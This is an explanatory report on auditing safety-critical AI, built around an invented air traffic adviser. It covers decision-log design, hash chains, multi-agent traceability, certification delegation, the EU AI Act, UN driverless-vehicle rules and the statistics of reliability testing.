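- the system starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre, or begins to bring the car to a safe stop;
- the car detects a collision or a severe failure.

Each entry contains the type of event, the reason for it, the date, and the time to within a second. A reader must be able to identify the software version installed at the time of the event. The data must survive a severe impact, remain retrievable when the car's main power supply has failed, and be readable through a standard connection. Manufacturers must also protect the data against manipulation. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest.

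The log entries required by UN Regulation 157 can establish whether the car or the driver was in control and whether the car had issued a takeover request. They contain no camera images and no record of how the system interpreted the road, so an investigator could learn that emergency braking began at 14:07:31 but not why it began so late. The regulation's purpose is therefore almost the opposite of EXP-09's, which is to explain the system's behaviour and leave others to determine individual responsibility.

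The amount of data partly explains the difference. Suppose a car has eight cameras, each taking 30 two-megapixel colour images a second. Uncompressed, those images take up more than five terabytes an hour. If the air traffic adviser makes a million suggestions a year and the inputs for each take up 200 kilobytes, a year's inputs take up only 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk.

### One entry, field by field

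Suppose the adviser's log contains this entry for the turn. All the values are invented.

| Field | Value | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Entry and time | No. 48,213, 14:07:31.4 UTC | Order of events |
| Model | Version 3.2, with a fingerprint of the file of weights | Whether a stored copy is the model that ran |
| Other software and computer | Input program 5.1, workstation 14 | Conditions for an exact replay |
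| Inputs | 12 radar tracks, flight plans, weather map from 14:05 | What the model received |
| Age of radar data | Freighter 22 seconds, all others 1 to 3 seconds | Missing or late information |
| Domain check | Passed: median radar age 2 seconds, limit 5 | Whether the system considered itself within its limits |
| Model output and confidence | Right 20° (0.91), right 30° (0.84), left 15° (0.22) | Alternatives and doubt |
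| Advice shown | "Turn right heading 020", at 14:07:31.9 | What the controller could know |
| Controller's response | Accepted at 14:07:34.2, radioed at 14:07:36 | Time to decide, and whether the instruction matched the advice |
| Controller | Duty code C-17 | Who was responsible, through the employer's list |
| Previous entry | Fingerprint of entry 48,212 | Later changes to the log |

The entry gives the investigator a lead because it shows that the radar data on the freighter were 22 seconds old, although the adviser was unfit for use with data older than five seconds. The domain check passed because it used the median age of all twelve tracks, which one old track hardly affects. At 450 knots, an aircraft covers 2.75 nautical miles in 22 seconds, slightly more than the 2.5 miles by which separation fell short. The investigator can now replay the decision with the freighter in its true position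 and see whether the adviser still suggests the turn. If the log had recorded only the result of the domain check, the investigator would not have known that the track was old.

The entry also records what the model produced separately from what the controller saw. The model rated a 30-degree turn almost as highly, but the screen showed neither this alternative nor the confidence. The investigator would have to find out what the 0.91 measures before drawing conclusions from it. It might mean that 91% of suggestions with this score proved safe in tests, or it might be an internal number that doesn't correspond to any such rate. If the adviser displayed a reason for the turn, the log should include that text too, though it may not be the real reason the model suggested the turn.

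The controller accepted the advice after 2.3 seconds, which might reflect a quick but competent check or no check at all. In a second paper, *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, Solozobov (2026) acknowledges that records alone also can't show whether a human override was a real judgment or a ceremonial one. Solozobov adds that many logs contain enough to replay a decision but not enough to evaluate it. To judge the controller fairly, the investigator would need to know how much else was happening on the screen and on the radio.

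The near miss happened four minutes later, so it isn't in the entry. In a log that nobody may change, the outcome has to go into a new entry that refers to number 48,213. The employer could then search for every suggestion that preceded a loss of separation.

To save space, Solozobov's format offers three tiers: basic information on every decision, more context on those that cross a threshold, and a full record for high-stakes decisions. This is risky if the threshold depends on the system's own assessment. The suggested turn had high confidence and passed the domain check, so a rule that expanded the record only for doubtful suggestions would have left out the age of the freighter's track. The tiers would save the adviser's employer at most 200 gigabytes a year, so it might as well keep everything.

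### How chained hashes reveal changes

Even a complete entry has little value if someone could have edited it after the near miss. The wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the AI Act doesn't require logs to be tamper-resistant, although Solozobov describes them that way. A common technique for guarding against edits uses the fingerprints in the table. Each fingerprint, which programmers call a hash, is a short value that a fixed procedure computes from a piece of data. Anyone who repeats the procedure on the same data gets the same hash.

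In a hash chain, the recorder computes each entry's hash and stores it in the next entry. That entry's own hash covers the stored value, so every hash depends on all earlier entries.

In a toy version, each entry contains only the number of degrees in a suggested turn. Starting from a hash of zero, we multiply the previous hash by 7, add the degrees and keep the last two digits to get each new hash. Later, someone changes the second entry from 20 degrees to 5.

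| Entry | Degrees | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 × 7 + 10 = 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20, later changed to 5 | 10 × 7 + 20 = 90 | 10 × 7 + 5 = 75 |
| 3 | 15 | 90 × 7 + 15 = 645, so 45 | 75 × 7 + 15 = 540, so 40 |

An auditor who recomputes the second hash gets 75 and finds 90 in the log. If the forger has also changed the 90 to 75, the mismatch moves to the third entry, where the auditor gets 40 and finds 45. The forger has to rewrite every later hash to hide the change. Even that fails if someone outside the organisation holds a copy of the latest hash. For example, the control centre could send the latest hash to the regulator every hour, and the forger could not change the regulator's copy.

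The toy procedure is easy to cheat, since changing 20 degrees to 120 leaves the hash at 90. Real logs use procedures such as SHA-256, which are designed to make it practically impossible to find different data with the same hash.

A hash chain can't detect entries that were false when they were logged. If the recorder logs "Turn right heading 020" while a fault leaves the screen blank, the chain preserves the false entry. It also can't reveal events that the recorder never logged, so an intact log may still be incomplete. Someone can delete the most recent entries undetected unless an outsider holds the hash of a deleted entry or knows how many entries there should be. If no outside copy exists, anyone who controls the recorder can rewrite the whole log and compute a new, consistent chain.

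Cryptographers have long known about these limits. According to Solozobov, a secure log design that Schneier and Kelsey published in 1999 keeps an intruder from altering entries made before the break-in without detection, but it can't stop the intruder from deleting entries or adding false ones afterwards. A more recent format for medical AI chains its entries together with the model's version and confidence. Solozobov reports that it detected nearly all tampering, but it does so only after the fact and depends on an outside notary service.

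### When several AI agents share a decision

Suppose the maker replaces the adviser with three AI agents, programs that each do part of the job and pass on their results. A weather agent from one company reports that the western route will be closed for 20 minutes. A traffic agent from another company examines the radar tracks and reports "no conflict to the east". A planning agent combines the reports and suggests the turn. The traffic agent's log contains the old track but not the turn. The planning agent's log contains the turn and the words "no conflict", but not the radar data. Each log could be complete and correct, yet no single log would contain both the turn and the radar data behind it.

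Solozobov's second paper describes this as a combination of scattered decisions, fragmented evidence and unclear responsibility. It scores four kinds of system on how readily they can fill the six groups of fields in Solozobov's format. Rule-based systems fill five by design, while systems of AI agents fill none completely. The scores come from Solozobov's own analysis, not from a count of real logs. The traffic agent illustrates why systems of AI agents have difficulty filling the fields. Its maker can record what the agent reported but cannot know what another company's agent did with the report.

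A partial remedy is to give the whole decision one identifying number, which every agent has to record and pass on. Each message should also refer to the messages it is based on. Solozobov cites a military battle management system that links its algorithms' messages in this way. The method works only if all the algorithms use the same message system, so the control centre would have to require this in its contracts with all three companies. It would also have to synchronise their clocks, because a one-second error could reverse the recorded order of a warning and an instruction.

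Linked logs show who sent what to whom, but not necessarily which step caused the outcome. The usual test of a step's influence is to run the process again from that step and see whether the result changes. But many agents choose their outputs partly at random, so everything after that step may also come out differently.

Mahale tested this on an artificial chain of four steps. One step retrieved the decisive information, and a later step normally acted on it but did the reverse one time in ten. The other two steps, including the first, had no influence on the result. When Mahale reran the chain from the first step with new random numbers, that step's measured effect was exactly as large as the retrieval step's, because the rerun had also repeated the retrieval. When Mahale reused the original random numbers, the measured effect of the two steps without influence fell to zero. However, the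 retrieval step's measured effect was also exactly zero in about one run in ten, because its direct influence and its influence through the later step cancelled out.

Agent logs should include the random numbers each step used. Without them, an investigator can't rerun the decision properly or tell a useless step from a decisive one whose effects happened to cancel. Even with them, an exact replay may fail, because the results can depend on which other requests the server was processing at the same time. Mahale also compared two reasonable rules for naming the responsible step. One picks the step at which the outcome became fixed, and the other picks the step whose own choice made the most difference. The rules gave different answers in 52 of 60 runs. Mahale has published a plan for testing such methods on a working system but hasn't carried it out, so it's unclear how often deployed agents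 would produce the same problems.

### Privacy and access

A log with names, voices and reaction times also records how employees work. A manager could use it to rank controllers by how quickly they accept advice. Controllers who knew this might wait a few seconds before clicking, which would make the log less informative. European accident law restricts the use of control-room and cockpit voice recordings for purposes other than safety investigation. The adviser's log would need similar limits on who may use the response times and for what purposes.

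Hash chains make privacy harder to protect. Under EU data protection law, people can sometimes have their personal data erased, but erasing a name from a chained entry breaks the chain. Designers can avoid this by storing personal data separately and putting only a hash of the data in the log. The employer can then delete the data without breaking the chain. However, a hash of a duty code alone offers little protection, because anyone can compute the hashes of a few hundred possible codes and look for a match. The recorder should therefore add a secret random number to the data before computing the hash, and the employer should delete that number along with the data. Nobody can then use the log to identify the controller, so the employer has to decide how long an investigation might still need to identify them.

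How much an investigator can find out also depends on their access to the model. Specialists in AI forensics distinguish roughly three levels. With black-box access, the investigator sees only the inputs and outputs, which are enough to establish that the turn was wrong. With grey-box access, the investigator might also get internal records, such as confidence scores and domain checks, and could run the old version on altered inputs to test whether the late radar data mattered. White-box access adds the weights, training data and development records. The investigator would need this access to look for reasons why version 3.2 behaved differently from its predecessor, such as too few storms in the new training data.

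These materials usually belong to different organisations. The maker has the model and its training data but may never see the radio recordings or the controller's responses. The control centre has those but may lack the software to decode the adviser's log. Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act require the provider and the deployer to keep logs only if they control them, so neither may have to keep logs held by a subcontractor. EASA's demand for decoding tools and documentation would help the control centre and the investigators read the log, but it doesn't give either of them the model's weights. EASA's September 2026 paper for aviation authorities leaves it to each authority to ask what audit access and test evidence it needs, what it can review directly, and what may need independent assessment.

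## Who carries out independent audits, and what they examine

An auditor with full access to the logs and the model still has to decide what to examine. For the air traffic adviser, the auditor can choose the maker's procedures, the design and the evidence for it, or the system in daily use.

An audit of procedures checks whether an organisation has rules for safe work and follows them. The auditor might ask for the reassessment that should have preceded version 3.2, with names and dates. An audit of the design checks whether the evidence supports the safety case. That auditor would look for recordings that appear in both the training and test data, and might notice that the domain check uses the median age of the radar tracks. An audit of operation examines what happened in service, such as which suggestions controllers accepted and how close the aircraft then came to each other.

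A maker can pass one of these audits and fail another. The flawed domain check could have passed a well-run, fully signed review, which would have satisfied an auditor of procedures. An auditor of operation could find the flaw without reading any code, by searching the log for suggestions based on a track more than five seconds old. But by then controllers would have been acting on those suggestions for days or months.

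### Who appoints and pays the auditor

The usual arrangements are as follows, though laws and contracts vary.

| Auditor | Who appoints | Who pays | Access | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate internal team | Management | The organisation | Potentially everything, including unfinished work | Management, and the regulator if it asks |
| Outside firm | The organisation | The organisation | Whatever the contract allows | The client, which may publish a certificate or summary |
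| Body approved by the state | Usually the organisation, from an official list | The organisation | Set by law | The organisation and the authorities; the public may see only a certificate |
| Regulator | The law | Taxpayers, fees from applicants, or both | Set by law, backed by the power to refuse approval | The regulator and the organisation; the public sees part of it |

However good its access, the internal team doesn't carry out an independent audit in the strict sense.

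Who pays the auditor matters less than the table might suggest. EASA charges applicants fees, so a manufacturer helps pay for its own examination, but it can't switch to another regulator. An outside audit firm, by contrast, can lose its client. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites the energy company Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen risked losing both sums if it upset Enron, and it was auditing some of its own work. One remedy is for a third party to choose and pay the auditor, which researchers have tried with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Even an auditor with no financial ties to the maker may miss the same faults if both learned from the same data and textbooks.

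### How aviation divides the work

Before an aircraft design can enter service, the manufacturer has to show that the design meets each applicable requirement, and someone has to confirm that it has done so. A large aircraft needs thousands of these confirmations, called compliance findings. The aviation authority issues the certificate, but it doesn't check every calculation behind it.

In Europe, a company that designs large aircraft must hold a design organisation approval from EASA. The company must have each compliance document checked and signed by an in-house engineer who did not prepare it. EASA audits the organisation and then concentrates its own technical review on selected parts of the design. It chooses them by how new and complex they are, how serious a failure would be, and how well the company has performed before. The company may approve minor design changes itself, so if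 retraining an onboard AI model counted as a minor change, the company could approve the retrained version.

The United States uses delegated certification. The FAA can authorise a unit of a manufacturer's own employees to make compliance findings on its behalf, under its supervision. Unlike the European engineer, who signs for the company, these employees represent the FAA, although the manufacturer pays them. In 2020, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, Congress tightened this system. The FAA must now approve each member of the unit. For certain critical new features, it must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will react before it can delegate findings. This second rule would suit AI advisers well, since the invented air traffic adviser was acceptable only on the assumption that controllers would catch 98% of its errors.

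Ground-based air traffic systems follow different rules. Under a 2023 European regulation, EASA itself certifies equipment that helps controllers keep aircraft apart, which would probably include the adviser. The control centre would also have to notify its supervising authority before using the adviser, and the authority would decide whether to review the change.

In the United States, the FAA both regulates and uses its traffic tool, SMART. A separate FAA office oversees the air traffic organisation, but both answer to the same administrator. The Department of Transportation's inspector general works outside the FAA and publishes audits of it, but can only recommend changes.

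### The argument over delegation

The best argument for delegation is that regulators have too few people and know too little about each design. According to Brundage and colleagues, government agencies often can't match private salaries or keep specialists. A manufacturer's engineers have spent years with the design, while an official may see it for a few weeks. Many findings are also routine. An FAA engineer adds little by watching a cabin panel go through a standard burn test, and could use the time to examine an unfamiliar flight control system.

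The shortage is probably worse for AI. EASA's September 2026 paper advises aviation authorities to set up a group with expertise in safety, operations, certification, data, cybersecurity, law and human factors. A small country's authority may struggle to find experts in half of those fields.

One argument against delegation is that an engineer who refuses to sign can delay a product on which their own employer depends. Brundage and colleagues describe delegation to the company seeking certification as a dangerous conflict of interest, especially under commercial pressure. They also warn that regulators without their own technical expertise can become "rubber stamps". Delegation can worsen this problem, because officials who stop making findings lose practice, which gives the regulator a stronger reason to delegate the next finding.

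Commercial flying became exceptionally safe while regulators delegated many of the findings to manufacturers' staff, which is evidence against the idea that delegation is always reckless. But accident reporting, flight testing and government research were improving safety over the same decades, so the overall record doesn't show what delegation contributed.

In deciding what to delegate, the type of finding seems to matter more than the general principle. In a burn test, the panel either passes or fails, and the regulator can repeat the test if it suspects cheating. Whether a test set contains enough thunderstorms is a matter of judgment, and commercial pressure can influence that judgment without anyone falsifying anything. Regulators could reasonably delegate pass-or-fail tests and keep the matters of judgment for themselves, at least until there are agreed thresholds. However, making those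 judgments requires exactly the specialists whom regulators have trouble hiring.

Brundage and colleagues use aviation mainly as a warning in their proposal for auditing the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Delegating audits to people on the manufacturer's payroll creates a conflict of interest, so they want auditors from outside the company. They want these auditors to be private but under public oversight, because the government has staffing problems. They recognise that outside auditors might still depend on fees from the companies they audit, and call for work on other ways to pay them.

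### Self-assessment and outside assessment under the AI Act

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market. Depending on the system, either the maker does the assessment itself, which the Act calls internal control, or a notified body does it. A notified body is an outside organisation that a member state has designated for the task.

| System | Who assesses it |
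|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The maker, if it has fully applied the official European standards; otherwise a notified body |
| Safety components in road traffic management or electricity supply | The maker |
| High-risk AI in medical devices | A notified body, under medical device law |
| AI in aircraft and air traffic systems | Aviation authorities, under aviation law |

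Oddly, an AI system that helps operate a power grid can go into use without an outside examination, while a program that reads brain scans cannot. Under internal control, the grid system's maker checks its own quality management and technical documentation, then signs a declaration that the system complies. Authorities can demand the documents later, but they may not do so until after a blackout.

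When a maker needs a notified body for a biometric system, it can usually choose which one, and it pays for the assessment. The body examines the maker's quality management and the system's documentation. It can see the training and test data where relevant, and can run its own tests if the maker's are unconvincing. It gets access to the trained model only if it gives reasons and other reasonable means have proved insufficient. This limit protects trade secrets, but it would restrict an investigator trying to find out why a model behaved in a particular way.

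The EU AI Act gives assessors little detail about what to check. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) breaks the Act's obligations down into concrete checks. Some are controls, which concern procedures and safeguards, and others are tests, which measure what a system does. The seven checks listed for human oversight are all controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over at any time and that a tamper-evident log exists. The air traffic adviser could pass all seven even if controllers accepted its advice in two seconds. A test would measure how many deliberately wrong suggestions controllers reject in a simulator.

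Buscemi and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that member states were still designating notified bodies. The requirements for high-risk systems have since been postponed, which gives member states more time.

### Certifying the organisation

A company can also hire a certification body to audit how it manages AI, usually against ISO/IEC 42001. This standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures an organisation follows to develop or use AI responsibly. Buscemi and colleagues note that the standard doesn't specify how to verify compliance with the AI Act.

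ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Auditors must understand AI technology and its risks as well as auditing, and the certification body must allow enough audit time for the organisation's size and use of AI. The general standard bars certification bodies from consulting on management systems, which addresses part of the conflict of interest seen in the Enron case. It also requires an initial audit in two stages, first of the organisation's readiness and then of its practice, followed by at least one visit a year and a full renewal every three years.

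These rules are sensible, but the client still chooses and pays the certification body. The certificate also covers only the management system. The adviser's maker could hold one while version 3.2 was giving bad advice, because the auditor would have sampled the maker's procedures and might never have run the model. A control centre therefore couldn't rely on the certificate as evidence that the adviser gives good advice.

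### The UN rules for automated driving

Rules for driverless vehicles now combine all three objects of audit. On June 24, 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved rules for systems that do all the driving, at least under stated conditions. These rules go well beyond Regulation 157, which covers lane-keeping.

Under the new rules, a manufacturer must run a safety management system covering development, production and use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the January draft, describes periodic internal and external audits of that system. The manufacturer must also present a safety case showing that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk within its operational design domain. The evidence comes from simulations, test tracks and real roads, and authorities may ask for demonstrations or more tests. Once the vehicles are in use,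 the manufacturer must monitor them, investigate safety-relevant events and report those events to the authorities.

The rules set few fixed limits. The draft requires that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision", and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that a system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Neither requirement sets a numerical threshold for assessors to apply. A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page in an index of vehicle regulation documents, confirms that the drafters chose to rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and reporting than on pass/fail tests. This is understandable, since no fixed set of tests could cover every street, but two competent authorities could disagree about the same safety case.

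Such disagreements matter because of how countries recognise approvals. The forum adopted the rules in two legal forms:

- UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement with 62 parties. An authority approves a vehicle type before sale, and the other countries applying the regulation accept that approval.
- Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China. It provides no mutual recognition, and each country decides how to put the rules into its own law.

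Under the 1958 agreement, a lenient authority's approval would be as valid abroad as a strict one's. Switzerland asked whether the draft's expertise requirements for authorities also applied to countries that receive approved vehicles, and the British representative replied that they applied only to the authority granting the approval. Most countries will therefore rely on an assessment that they may lack the expertise to repeat.

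Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives governments six months to object, although UN News had expected the regulation to take effect about a month after the June vote. It will be adopted and take effect when the six months end unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties, meaning at least 13, object. That seems unlikely, because the countries that voted in June were unanimous, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The article also quotes an official who expects the regulation to enter into force in January 2027.

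American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the vote doesn't change that. Sidley thought the United States would almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own regulations. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, announced in *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* that it is instead preparing to replace its voluntary guidance from 2017. The proposed topics include safety cases and safety management systems. Voluntary guidance won't require a robotaxi company to show its safety case to an outside auditor.

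Governments were already discussing changes to the rules in October. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises documents that include a British list of requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no instructions for assessing them. The European Commission proposed more uniform audits of safety management systems and mutual recognition of certificates. It also wants explicit rules for how findings from vehicles in use should lead to corrections and a review of the approval. Without such rules, a manufacturer could report a problem faithfully and still keep its approval unchanged.

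In a presentation listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the Netherlands suggests going further towards auditing organisations, with an AI management system that would cover data, model development, testing and changes. It says this would avoid the need for AI tests for each product and renewed approval for each model update. That would save a lot of work, but it puts too much trust in procedures. Somebody outside the development team should at least test each retrained version before vehicles use it on public roads.

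### Auditing the assembled system

Many of the errors in the adviser example arise from interactions between parts, such as the late radar track that the domain check let through. Separate audits of the radar, the model and the screen could therefore all find no faults. Aviation engineers have long required evidence about how the assembled system behaves, as well as about its components.

Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, looked for comparable work on AI. Their searches in November 2024, together with their own collection, produced 4,259 documents. After removing duplicates and screening the rest, they kept 58 that treated the integration of an AI system as central to an audit. Because the original total included duplicates and papers on other subjects, these figures don't show that only about 1% of AI audits consider integration. Most work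 published after the searches is missing.

Even among the 58, thorough audits of whole systems were rare. Thirty included the environment in which people use the system. Davis and colleagues found that many documents treated measurements of the model as if they described the whole system. In one example, researchers said they were auditing systems for detecting skin cancer but measured only the accuracy of the models. Few documents assessed qualities specific to integration:

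| Quality | What an auditor would check in the adviser | Documents out of 58 |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | Whether the radar feed and the input program use the same format and software version | 6 |
| Completeness | Whether every aircraft in the sector reaches the model | 5 |
| Oversight | Who has the authority to reject advice or switch the adviser off | 4 |

The review also cites a count by Rismani and colleagues of published measures for responsible AI. More than 57% of those measures applied to the model, and 3% applied to the full system.

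Of the 58 documents in the review, 38 describe audits that nobody has yet carried out, proposing or outlining an approach instead of applying an existing one. Twenty concerned healthcare and only three concerned transport, so the review contains little evidence about practice in aviation or driving. Nearly three-quarters of the audits were internal, and developers of the audited system took part in 27. Davis and colleagues say this is partly because outsiders often can't get the data or the model.

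Access is even harder when several companies supply the parts. Only 15 documents discussed a direct role for outside suppliers, and developers of a general-purpose model rarely worked with the companies building on it to trace a fault through the whole system. In the three-agent version of the adviser, the weather, traffic and planning companies could each commission a competent audit of their own agent, but none of the auditors would have reason to ask how old the radar data could be before "no conflict to the east" stopped being true.

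Britain's approval authority has raised a similar problem for cars. It is considering whether a supplier could get a driving system approved separately and then sell it to several carmakers, so that one audit could serve many vehicle models. But the authority warns in its paper that the supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and that it could be unclear which of them is legally responsible. It suggests that the supplier and carmaker share requirements for safety management and still test the system in the finished vehicle.

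## What mathematics says about testing and second reviewers

Probability theory limits how strongly a long test without failures, or a second opinion, can support the claim that a system is safe. Most of the arguments about testing date from the early 1990s and concern conventional software, but the basic calculation doesn't depend on how the program works internally, so it also applies to neural networks.

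### How many failure-free hours a claim needs

If a system fails at a constant average rate of r per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−rn). A tester who sees no failure in n hours can rule out any rate that would have made that result unlikely, which by convention means a chance of 5% or less. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, or about 3. So n failure-free hours support, at 95% confidence, only the claim that the rate is below about 3/n.

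The table applies this to the rates that aviation regulators allow for minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic failures.

| Claimed rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One system running day and night | 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

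A single failure during the test would raise the last requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined ways around the limits of testing. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. A tester would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. A popular shortcut was to fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from a program whose failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

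### What other evidence can add

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines how an assessor's prior knowledge affects what can be concluded from a test. It uses Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior belief and update it with data. An assessor with no prior knowledge who has seen 1,000 hours without a failure should give only even odds that the next 1,000 will also be free of failures. To conclude from those 1,000 hours that the system has an even chance of running a million hours without a failure, the assessor must have been nearly that confident before the test.

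Littlewood and Strigini found the usual grounds for such a belief weak. If a development method has succeeded on all n of its past projects, its chance of succeeding on the next one is (n+1)/(n+2), again assuming no prior knowledge. After ten successes, the eleventh product still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

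They concluded that even if engineers built a system this reliable, nobody would know until it had been in use for a very long time. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years to collect three billion hours. The target isn't absurd, since a rate of one failure per billion hours still gives that fleet about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years.

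Software certification in aviation therefore relies on development practice. DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting failure rates because "currently available methods did not provide results in which confidence can be placed" (quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*). Littlewood and Strigini objected that this means requiring a very low failure probability and then certifying the software by another, insufficient method. They preferred designs in which the software doesn't have to be so reliable. For example, British nuclear guidance at the time didn't let anyone assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant also needed separate safety mechanisms.

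Faster computers have changed part of this. A computer that replayed 100 of the invented air traffic adviser's decisions a second would get through three billion in less than a year. But the adviser makes only a million suggestions a year, so nearly all of the test traffic would have to come from a simulator. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that doubt then shifts to whether the test environment and the program that marks the answers can be trusted. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and it changes with technology and experience.

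### Whether prior evidence can carry a trained model

Developers know something about a car before they put it on the road, so a fair calculation should give some credit for careful design. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) calculated how much in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/n rule, an automated car must cover 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it does at least as well. Kalra and Paddock (2016) give the same figure in *Driving to Safety*.

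Zhao and colleagues then suppose that the engineers are already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. For the other 10%, they make the most pessimistic assumption this allows, that the car is only just worse than a human. The odds start at 9 to 1 in the car's favour, and 95% confidence means 19 to 1, so the road test has to roughly double them. That takes 69 million miles without a fatality, because the worse car would drive that far without one 47% of the time and the safer car 99% of the time. If the engineers start with only 10% confidence, the odds have to rise 171-fold. That takes 476 million miles, more than the calculation without any prior requires.

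So prior evidence can cut the driving by three-quarters, but the driving then only raises confidence from 90% to 95%, and the 90% has to come from somewhere else. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) bases it on the fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks and turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. For trained models in aircraft there is hardly any such history. Zhao and colleagues note that engineers can't yet prove a learned component correct, and suggest basing the prior confidence on simple conventional parts, such as a subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby hold that very high confidence requires a thorough understanding of how a critical component works inside, which they describe as infeasible for machine learning. Prior evidence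 therefore helps with the conventional software around a model but does little for the model itself.

Retraining makes safety harder to demonstrate, because each version needs its own test results, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out. Suppose the adviser makes a million suggestions a year and its maker installs a new version every three months. Each version then makes 250,000 suggestions. Even if none of them leads to a loss of separation, the 3/n rule supports only a rate below 12 per million, which could still mean up to 12 losses a year.

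The decision log also affects which safety claims are justified. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a monitor that can overrule a car's driving software. It shows that a log which counts the monitor's failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. Sorting the failures is hard when the monitor has intervened, because a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to use the data recorded before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it. The adviser's employer would face the same problem with every suggestion that a controller rejected.

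A better strategy is to test two programs separately. Suppose the adviser suggests a dangerous heading once in 10,000 times, and a conventional guard program fails to block one dangerous heading in 1,000. Engineers could check both figures with modest testing. If the two programs fail independently, a dangerous heading gets through once in 10 million suggestions. Showing that rate directly would take 30 years of service without a failure. But both programs use the same radar data, so when the freighter's position was 22 seconds old, both had it wrong, and multiplying the two rates would have made the system look safer than it was.

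### When a second reviewer shares the blind spots

The same problem affects any second check, including an audit. Let pA and pB be the chances that reviewers A and B miss a fault, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if one reviewer's miss says nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always miss the same faults. The chance that both miss is:

pApB + ρ√(pA(1−pA)pB(1−pB))

The first term is the chance for independent reviewers, and the second is the penalty for shared blind spots. If each reviewer misses one fault in ten, the results are:

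| Correlation ρ | Chance that both miss | Share of A's misses that B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.055 | 45% |
| 1 | 0.1 | None |

Hiring more reviewers of the same kind doesn't help much. If every pair of n reviewers has correlation ρ, together they are equivalent to n/(1+(n−1)ρ) independent reviewers. With a correlation of 0.5, nine reviewers are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never raises that figure above two.

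Testing can rarely distinguish a low correlation between program failures from zero, so it is tempting to assume zero. Butler and Finelli imagine program versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably still show no joint failure, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. Knight and Leveson studied separately written programs with failure rates high enough to measure, and found that they failed together far more often than independence predicts.

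Engineers can avoid estimating the correlation by pairing a very reliable program with one simple enough that it may contain no faults at all. Burns and Littlewood build on the argument for this design in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*. If engineers can justify putting the chance that the adviser's guard contains any fault at 1 in 100, and the adviser errs once in 10,000 times, both will fail together at most about once in a million times, however correlated their failures are. This works only if the guard's requirements cover late radar data, because a program that perfectly implements an incomplete requirement will still let the freighter through.

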